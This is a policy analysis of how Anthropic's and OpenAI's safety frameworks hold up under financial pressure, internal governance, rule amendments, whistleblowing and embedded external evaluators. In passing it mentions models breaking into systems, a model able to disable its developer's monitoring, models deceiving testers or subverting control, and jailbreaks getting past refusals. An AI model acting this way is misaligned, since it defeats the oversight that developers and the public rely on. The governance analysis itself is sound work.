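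Customers are most likely to pay for safety that benefits them. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records or delete its files. The bank gains very little from a filter that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, though the rest of the world gains a lot. So even careful buyers would reward only some of the measures in a safety framework.

Large customers could ask for more. Rijo reports that about 250 of them each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic over the previous year, which should give them some influence over contract terms. There is little public evidence on whether they use it to demand tests for catastrophic risks. The Pentagon used its influence to demand fewer restrictions. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September. Competition could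 add to the pressure to loosen restrictions. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether American companies will rethink their guardrails as open Chinese models with fewer limits improve.

The evidence on how investors view caution is mixed. Liu reports that some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed with its growth around the time of the August pause, and Wallstreetcn thought the pause might affect OpenAI's plans to sell shares. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tells investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents and testing, and to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models. That is reasonable advice for someone buying shares, but it presents caution partly as a threat to the investment.

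Anthropic's successful share sale is weak evidence either way. Investors paid more than the expected price eight days after the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the disclosure didn't deter them. They may have seen it as good news, since faster research is part of the business plan.

How far a delay should lower a company's share price depends on what investors learn from it. If a delay pushed back all of a company's future revenue and costs by one month, and investors wanted a return of 12% a year, its shares should lose about 1% of their value, or roughly $14 billion for Anthropic. If investors concluded instead that the company had permanently lost its lead, the fall could be many times larger. Announcing the length and purpose of a delay in advance might therefore reduce the loss.

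### What a public benefit corporation may do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. That status makes an expensive delay easier to defend. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in order to protect public debate. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

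The legal form permits delay but does not require it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how it measures its benefit to society, so its board could decide that releasing a model quickly benefits society. There is also little precedent, because the listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and none has had to choose between earning billions in revenue and avoiding a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's founders will hold just over half of the ordinary votes, which protects the company from impatient shareholders as long as the founders are willing to wait.

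### Could insurance make safety pay?

In theory, an insurer would charge a careful company less. Suppose poor safeguards mean a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and good ones halve it. If a policy pays out up to $1 billion, the fair premium falls from $10 million to $5 million. The company saves $5 million a year, far less than the $2 billion that a month's delay would cost. If the policy covered $500 billion in damage, the saving would be $2.5 billion a year, enough to pay for the delay.

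The percentages are invented to illustrate why the limit on cover matters. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. If that is right, insurance can reward a company for preventing ordinary accidents but offers little reward for preventing the disasters that frameworks address.

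Insurance exclusions, which remove AI losses from a policy, could weaken or strengthen a developer's financial incentive to improve safety. A developer that can't get cover can't lower its premium by being safer. But a hospital whose own insurer excludes AI might insist on a safer supplier, or ask the supplier to pay for any damage. There is too little evidence on how common such exclusions are, and on whether insurers inspect a developer's safeguards before setting a price, to tell which effect is stronger.

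Liability has a similar limit. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $6 trillion in damage, its owners would bear at most a quarter of the cost. Victims would also have to prove that the company's model caused the harm, which might be difficult if a criminal had used several models. The threat of lawsuits probably encourages companies to prevent common, traceable harms more than rare, enormous ones.

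So the strong form looks mostly false for catastrophic risks on present evidence. The weak form looks true for short delays by well-funded companies and untested for longer ones.

### When the money runs short

A commitment could fail slowly. For example, a company's growth could drop to 5% a quarter just as payments for new data centres begin. It has a model ready, but the safeguards need four more months. It plans to raise money in two months, and investors want to see the model on sale first. Its leaders would have a strong motive to use a waiver or rewrite the standard, and they might sincerely argue that a bankrupt company can't protect anyone.

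A company with plenty of money can still drop a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped its pledge in the same month that it raised a reported $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving promises in place that a company wouldn't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty is good, but a company short of cash could use it to withdraw almost any expensive promise.

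If the market for AI collapsed, the problem would be worse. A company might want to keep its promises but be unable to, because it had no money for monitoring, security staff or outside tests. Stopping all development wouldn't solve this, because somebody would still have to guard the weights of existing models. A buyer might acquire those weights cheaply without having made any of the original company's promises.

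One hedge would be a separate fund that creditors couldn't claim, with enough money to keep the company's most dangerous models secure for a year or two. American nuclear operators must similarly set money aside to dismantle their plants. The fund would be cheapest to create while investors are still enthusiastic.

### Financial indicators

The most useful figure is cash runway, or how long a company's money would last without the delayed model. Suppose a company has $100 billion in cash and spends $80 billion a year. If its existing models bring in $60 billion a year, its cash will last five years. If customers leave and revenue falls to $30 billion a year, it will last two. An auditor should look at both cases and be somewhat wary of counting a line of credit, because lenders and customers may become more cautious at the same time.

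An auditor could assess how much room a company has to slow down by tracking what share of its computing commitments it can cancel or postpone, and at what penalty. As a starting point, roughly one quarter of Anthropic's commitments have conditions or termination rights, although suppliers may hold some of those rights.

A company could also publish the share of its computing that goes to monitoring, dangerous-capability tests and safety research. Companies will define safety research differently, so the change in this share after a bad quarter would be more informative than its level. If the share falls whenever growth slows, the safeguards depend on the company's growth.

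Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November, so anyone can see how investors react when it announces a delay. The best measure is how its share price moves relative to those of other AI companies on the same day, which removes the effect of news that affects the whole market. Anthropic could make the cost of delay much easier to estimate by reporting how much of its revenue comes from models more than six months old. If most of it comes from those older models, a month's wait costs far less than $2 billion.

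## Will the company apply the rules it wrote?

A company that can afford to hold back a dangerous model still has to decide to do it. The people who decide usually run the business too, and they have a lot of influence over the wording of the rules. So it matters who can overrule them and how easily they can change a rule that has become inconvenient.

### Who can stop a release?

Anthropic staff draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it regardless of the feedback. Unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only hear about it "promptly" afterwards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to tell both bodies of a decision to deploy before going ahead. The earlier rule was better, because a board can object much more easily to a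 release that hasn't happened yet.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of version 3.0, Mowshowitz complains that the policy has no gate before deployment. That is true of the Risk Reports, which are timed by the calendar rather than by releases. But there is still a kind of gate, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, has to approve relevant deployment decisions.

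OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited power. The company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who can decide for the whole group. Leadership can also decide on a release without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Under the framework, the group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

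OpenAI's board is the stronger check. It can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. When the company restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the framework allowed it.

| Body | Can it stop a release? | What it sees | Who appoints it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | The full Risk Report and the feedback on it | The board appoints the chief executive; the policy doesn't say who picks the officer |
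| Anthropic's board | Under the policy, only if marginal risk is central, though any board can replace a chief executive | The report and the decision, usually afterwards | Stockholders and the Trust |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if marginal risk is central; it can also demand an outside review | The same reports, plus regular briefings | The trustees elect their successors, under the terms published in 2023 |
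| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it recommends | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | Yes | The group's recommendation | The board appoints the chief executive |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Yes | Whatever reports it asks for | OpenAI's non-profit foundation, since the restructuring |

Google DeepMind has no row because its framework leaves the deciding body unnamed.

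The most independent bodies also have the least access to the evidence. Anthropic's trustees don't owe their positions to the chief executive, but they normally learn of a decision after he has made it. OpenAI's advisers see the test results early, but the person they advise can decline to reappoint them. On paper, OpenAI's board has the best combination of independence and power. There seems to be no public case of either company's board blocking a release, so it is hard to say how effective these powers are.

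### Who can change the rules?

The power to amend the framework is a bigger weakness than any gap in the table, because leaders who can rewrite a rule don't need to break it or ask for an exception.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the rules and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does for releases. The people the rules are supposed to restrain can therefore change them unless the board steps in. Anthropic's procedure is better because its board has to approve every change. But the same two people who apply the policy also propose the changes, and the board only has to consult the Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which can have much the same effect as a small amendment.

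Comparing the old and new texts shows whether a change loosened the rules for the next model, but not why the company made it. To help work out why, a reader can ask what the company has learned since the last revision and whether it would have wanted the change if its next model had been harmless.

A company could also show that it isn't loosening a rule to get a particular model out by applying the looser rule only to models whose training begins after the amendment. The change would then not help it release a model already in training. If the company had instead learned that the old rule was pointless, following it for one more model would be a nuisance. Stricter rules could still apply immediately, since they don't make a release easier.

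### Anthropic's insiders, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for its most capable models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

The old standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. It still covered "basic" insiders, who had no such access. The company therefore stopped requiring protection against the employees who could steal the weights most easily.

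Anthropic explained that the threshold for known weapons concerned many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights didn't change the risk much. This argument about probability is sensible, but it seems to underrate the damage from one theft. A single employee who put the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

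The change does badly on both questions. The changelog cites no new evidence, and Anthropic could have made the same argument when it revised the policy on 31 March. It may have discovered while building the safeguards that these insiders were very hard to stop, but it didn't give that as its reason. The new text also clearly required less for Opus 4.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic released its previous major model 87 days before Opus 4, so an amendment made on a random day between the two releases would have had about a 9% chance of falling in the last eight days. Companies also naturally reread a standard just before they first use it. Still, the approaching deadline seems to explain the timing better than any discovery does, even if Anthropic sincerely believed its argument.

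### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed specific required safeguards. In October 2024 the company made its requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", and decided against having its board approve tests in advance because the best tests changed too often. It kept some countable items. In the May 2025 policy, for example, it expected that meeting the security standard would take roughly 5–10% of employees. Since February 2026, Anthropic has asked developers to make a strong argument that future models are safe, because it found fixed lists "overly rigid".

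Suppose a list of safeguards requires two people to approve every download of a model's weights. An auditor with access to the logs could check compliance in an afternoon. A company might instead argue that automated monitoring gives the same protection. It could be right, and the monitoring might even work better, but an expert would need several weeks to check the argument, and a second expert might disagree.

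Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Anthropic accepts part of this, since it writes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

There is more evidence of learning here than in the insider case. Anthropic had been moving in this direction since 2024, well before the strictest safeguards were due, and a fixed list can become outdated. But it took the last step when those safeguards were nearly due and it doubted it could provide all of them alone. Anthropic could show that arguments are as demanding as lists by writing down, before it tests a model, which results would defeat its argument.

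The current policy also gives Anthropic leeway on existing safeguards. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep to the description or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. A safeguard could therefore lapse in January and the public might not learn of it until the summer.

### Dangers and drills that disappeared

Both companies have also removed whole subjects. In May 2025 Anthropic's main safety policy listed cyberattacks as an ability that required significant investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz noticed that version 3.0 no longer had this entry, and he wondered whether the models would have passed every test. Anthropic removed the entry shortly before cyberattacks became the field's most visible problem, though the entry required only testing and reporting and might not have prevented the summer's break-ins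 by Anthropic's models.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It released a major model, o3, the next day. The gap was shorter than in the insider case, but the timing is less suspicious because OpenAI had rated an earlier model, o1, "medium" for persuasion, and the old framework blocked release only above that level. The change looks more like a decision about scope than an attempt to avoid a rule that was about to apply.

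The loss of rehearsals drew less notice. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised procedures for emergencies, including a pause in training, and exercises to practise them. The current policy doesn't mention either. OpenAI "deprioritized" its safety drills in April 2025, preferring to have people attack its safeguards continuously. Such attacks can show whether a filter works, but not whether managers know how to stop a training run or whether anyone would obey the order.

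### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would replace much of its framework. Axios called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023, although the version in force is from April 2025. OpenAI said instead that it would "evolve" the framework, and told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

The revision was late by OpenAI's own standard. In version 2, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level first, so OpenAI had to apply version 2, which describes safeguards for High models in some detail but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls even the High standard "super vague".

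Version 2 instead relies on the duty to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but on 7 August the company paused only part of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI could defensibly reply that it had not yet concluded Astra was Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it reached that conclusion. But it has described only the protections for Astra and does not seem to have published a general Critical standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare those protections with.

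The announcement came eleven days after the rule first seemed to apply, but also after an incident that taught OpenAI a great deal, so the timing can't separate the two explanations. However, OpenAI has so far added monitoring and isolation, and it released Astra under the old text without loosening it first. Both facts suggest that the company is acting on what it learned. The best test will be to apply the new framework to the events of August. If it would have let OpenAI continue with Astra without pausing anything, the company will have removed the one rule that visibly slowed it down.

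### The dispute over the preparedness team

A company also needs people to apply its rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework created a dedicated preparedness team, according to a summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed that account and added that the company called the change streamlining before a share offering.

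An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts match on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mainly on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The arrangement could even work better if the cybersecurity assessors now sit closer to the engineers who build the defences.

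The reorganisation could leave nobody looking at the risks together. OpenAI's framework warns that a model good at both hacking and working alone could disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. A biology specialist might not notice this. If Jain's office combines the assessments before they reach the Safety Advisory Group, the reorganisation may not matter much. OpenAI could settle the question by saying who writes the combined assessment and how many people work on it full-time.

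### Three dismissals in October

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". In the Associated Press report, which covered both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

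The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A lab has good reasons to punish leaks, especially when its secrets could help someone build a dangerous model. It could also enforce a secrecy rule selectively. One useful test would be whether OpenAI gave the same treatment to employees who shared information just as carelessly with a customer or supplier. An independent lawyer could compare the cases and publish a conclusion without revealing secrets.

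Other employees at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an evaluator. Whoever is right, the cautious choice for someone who finds a gap in the monitoring is to tell METR less, unless the company explains clearly what staff may share.

### Reporting a broken rule from inside

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

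The list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who told METR about a serious danger could be right and still have no protection under this part of the law. Adding approved evaluators to the list would fix this and also make it clearer which conversations a company may punish employees for.

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or by name, and they can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejects. If a report turns out to be true and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

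Anthropic's current policy improves on the May 2025 version, in which anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who might have made the decision in question. Reports about that officer must now also go to a board member. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the biggest decisions jointly with the officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, so it could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have signed it.

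OpenAI says in its framework that any employee can raise a concern, and that the company will investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The framework includes no commitment to regular reports to the board or an outside review.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision made internal checking slightly harder. The company used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it only has to share them with 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Those employees can't report a misleading redaction unless they know what it hides. Anthropic's wish to limit leaks is understandable, since the company has grown quickly.

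### What happened after known breaches

There are few confirmed breaches, and most are minor. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late during the first year of its policy, and that in some other tests it might have been able to get slightly better performance from its models. It judged that neither lapse had made its models meaningfully less safe. Reporting small lapses is a good habit, but it is little evidence of how the company would handle a serious one.

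A more important case is in dispute. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, and the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before the company uses such a model widely internally. OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only if the model can also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

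The Midas Project's reading seems to fit the text better. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but its list of required safeguards doesn't make it a condition. OpenAI's reading may still be what the drafters meant. The trouble is that OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and released the model before anyone else could give a view.

There is also evidence that OpenAI follows its rules when this is expensive. Besides pausing work on Astra, it began strengthening its biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were only approaching the High level, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It would probably not have done any of these things if it did not take its framework seriously.

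### The case for letting companies change the rules

Defenders of revision argue, with good reason, that a company unable to change a bad rule would eventually ignore it, or follow it and make people less safe. OpenAI's first framework, for instance, checked a model's safeguards by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. If the model refused to answer, it looked safe, even if a determined attacker could have got round the refusal. OpenAI later called this approach flawed and replaced it with separate tests of each safeguard.

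Publicly revising a rule is also more honest than silently breaking it, because critics can compare the old and new versions and object, as they did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

This justifies letting companies change their rules, but they don't need to be able to do so days before a release. Mowshowitz says he would accept the word "commitment" for something a company could change only through a slower and clearer procedure. One option is to let the chief executive tighten any rule immediately, but require the Trust's approval and a 90-day wait to loosen one. The company could still correct its mistakes, and it would have to follow the old rule only for models it planned to release within those 90 days. If the old rule were dangerous, the Trust could waive the wait and explain why.

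### Signs that the rules are slipping

A company will probably rewrite its rules gradually. For example, a team might discover in March that it can't finish a required safeguard by the launch in May. Someone correctly points out that the rule was badly drafted. In April the company fixes the drafting, and the new version no longer requires the safeguard. Everyone involved may believe they have improved the framework. An unpunished breach is more likely when a rule is vague, because leaders can adopt a convenient interpretation and employees can't be sure there is anything to report.

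An auditor could record the number of days between each amendment and the next major release. A single case is weak evidence, as the o3 example shows. But if a company releases a model every 60 days and four loosening amendments in a row fall in the ten days before a release, chance is a poor explanation, since the odds of randomly timed amendments doing this are about one in 1,300. The auditor should also record whether each amendment tightens or loosens what the next model needs. Simply counting changes can mislead, because five new reporting duties may matter less than one deleted safeguard.

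Staff departures are informative if the auditor compares them with a normal rate. If 10% of a company's employees leave each year but nine of its thirty safety assessors do, something is probably wrong, although rivals may just be offering them more money. It would be especially useful to know who leaves OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because members serve one-year terms and leadership can remove a critic by not renewing the appointment, without outsiders ever hearing about it.

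Companies could also publish how many internal reports they receive and how many they uphold. Anthropic already collects these figures for its board. If it received 40 reports in a year and upheld ten, the process would appear to work. If it upheld none, either the staff misunderstand the policy or the investigators are protecting the company. If a company with thousands of employees received no reports, its staff probably don't know about the process or don't trust it.

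## Can outsiders check what the company says?

Anyone can compare two versions of a framework and see what the company changed. But outsiders can't see whether the company ran a test properly, or left a safeguard switched off for a week, unless the company lets them look. So frameworks also depend on there being enough competent, independent reviewers, on those reviewers seeing the important evidence, and on the company acting on what they find.

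Anthropic plans to have outsiders review its Risk Reports, but it calls this an experiment and admits in its policy that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice".

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review of any report.

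This leaves a gap, because a heavily redacted report on a model that could replace biological weapons experts wouldn't require a reviewer unless the model had also crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has done more than the minimum, since METR reviewed part of its February report months before the company said it had met that threshold.

The rules on who may review are fairly strict. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers and their managers can't own a stake in the company or have a relative, partner or housemate there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

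The timing is weaker, because reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, usually after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report, though they may not have been subject to the 30-day request.

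### From a veto to employee-like access

METR's terms at Anthropic improved a good deal during the autumn of 2026. On 1 September METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, based mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed it off.

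Anthropic could still block publication of the next review, or remove any passage from it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can influence a review without being used, because reviewers know which sentences might lead the company to block publication.

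Anthropic gave up the veto in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that they can publish without Anthropic's consent. The company can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

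Access inside the company matters because much of the danger now comes before a model is released. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who receives only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere its staff use the model.

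### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but says the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agrees about its own part, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

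| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Six people with employee-like access | Its own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
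| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitoring may follow | Samples of models and records from that run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | Results on released models only |
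| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Some lessons and findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Each assessor covers a narrow subject, and talking to staff is difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

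Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week. Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so publicly. The rule reasonably protects against gossip and misunderstandings, but it works much less well when the records are missing too. An approved list also makes it easier for a manager to guess who talked, and OpenAI's staff already have reason to be careful after the October dismissals.

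Under its agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If such a model deceived its testers, Transluce couldn't tell the public, but it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will get the full findings. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which is little help with a model that OpenAI doesn't plan to release.

### What a redacted report still tells a reader

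Redaction can leave readers unable to fully check a report's conclusions. In its two publications of 5 November on Anthropic, METR could freely state its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence for them.

The company has real reasons for secrecy. It says some of the information could help malicious actors, and details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Sharing secrets with an evaluator also gives thieves another place to steal them. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

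Readers can still tell roughly how much is missing. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The conclusions are also more credible because some were inconvenient for Anthropic. If the company had been using redactions to hide bad news, it would probably have started by redacting METR's doubts about the automated-research threshold.

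Readers can't weigh the evidence themselves, so those who don't trust METR have little to check its judgement against. A second evaluator could help by reading the same material and publishing its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates were far apart, readers would know that the hidden evidence was open to interpretation.

Some evidence is left out of reports without being redacted. In its updated review of the February report, METR notes that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, yet the report relied substantially on unpublished tests and an internal survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave these out. Anthropic now promises to disclose every redaction, but that promise doesn't cover what a company leaves out when it summarises a survey in one sentence.

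Many secrets also become less useful to rivals over time. A chart that would help a rival today may be nearly useless in 18 months, so Anthropic could promise to publish redacted evidence after that time unless publishing it would still be dangerous. Readers could then check whether METR had judged well, though too late to help anyone deciding what to do now. An evaluator who knows that readers will eventually see the evidence also has a strong reason to be careful.

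### What auditors and bank examiners learned

The United States began requiring listed companies to have independent auditors in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929, but auditors still depended on their clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors and created a board to inspect audit firms, though companies still pay their own auditors.

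Anthropic's rule that the Trust must approve reviewers follows the same logic as having independent directors hire the auditor. OpenAI's pilot follows this logic less closely, because the company approves the individual Transluce staff. Goodfire's role looks even less like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help OpenAI make its models safer, but a firm that helps fix a model shouldn't also certify it.

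METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, so neither has Andersen's problem in its usual form. But both still depend on the companies for access. An evaluator that loses access can't do its most valuable work, and its donors may then prefer to fund one that still has access.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. He also argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it checks. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence test for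 accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had ever lived with or dated the people they audit. Anthropic's rule covers partners and housemates, but apparently not former ones or close friends.

Gyges is right about authority. His broader conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check looks too strong, because in November METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were below the threshold. Legal authority isn't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

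### Are there enough auditors?

The law will soon create more demand for reviewers. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the audits start in 2028. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors, so the auditors may start a month before the internal standards they are supposed to check are in place.

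The lack of standards is a bigger problem than the dates. A financial auditor compares a company's books with detailed accounting rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks outside review is valuable but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. She thinks the evidence itself has to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and eventually develop standards.

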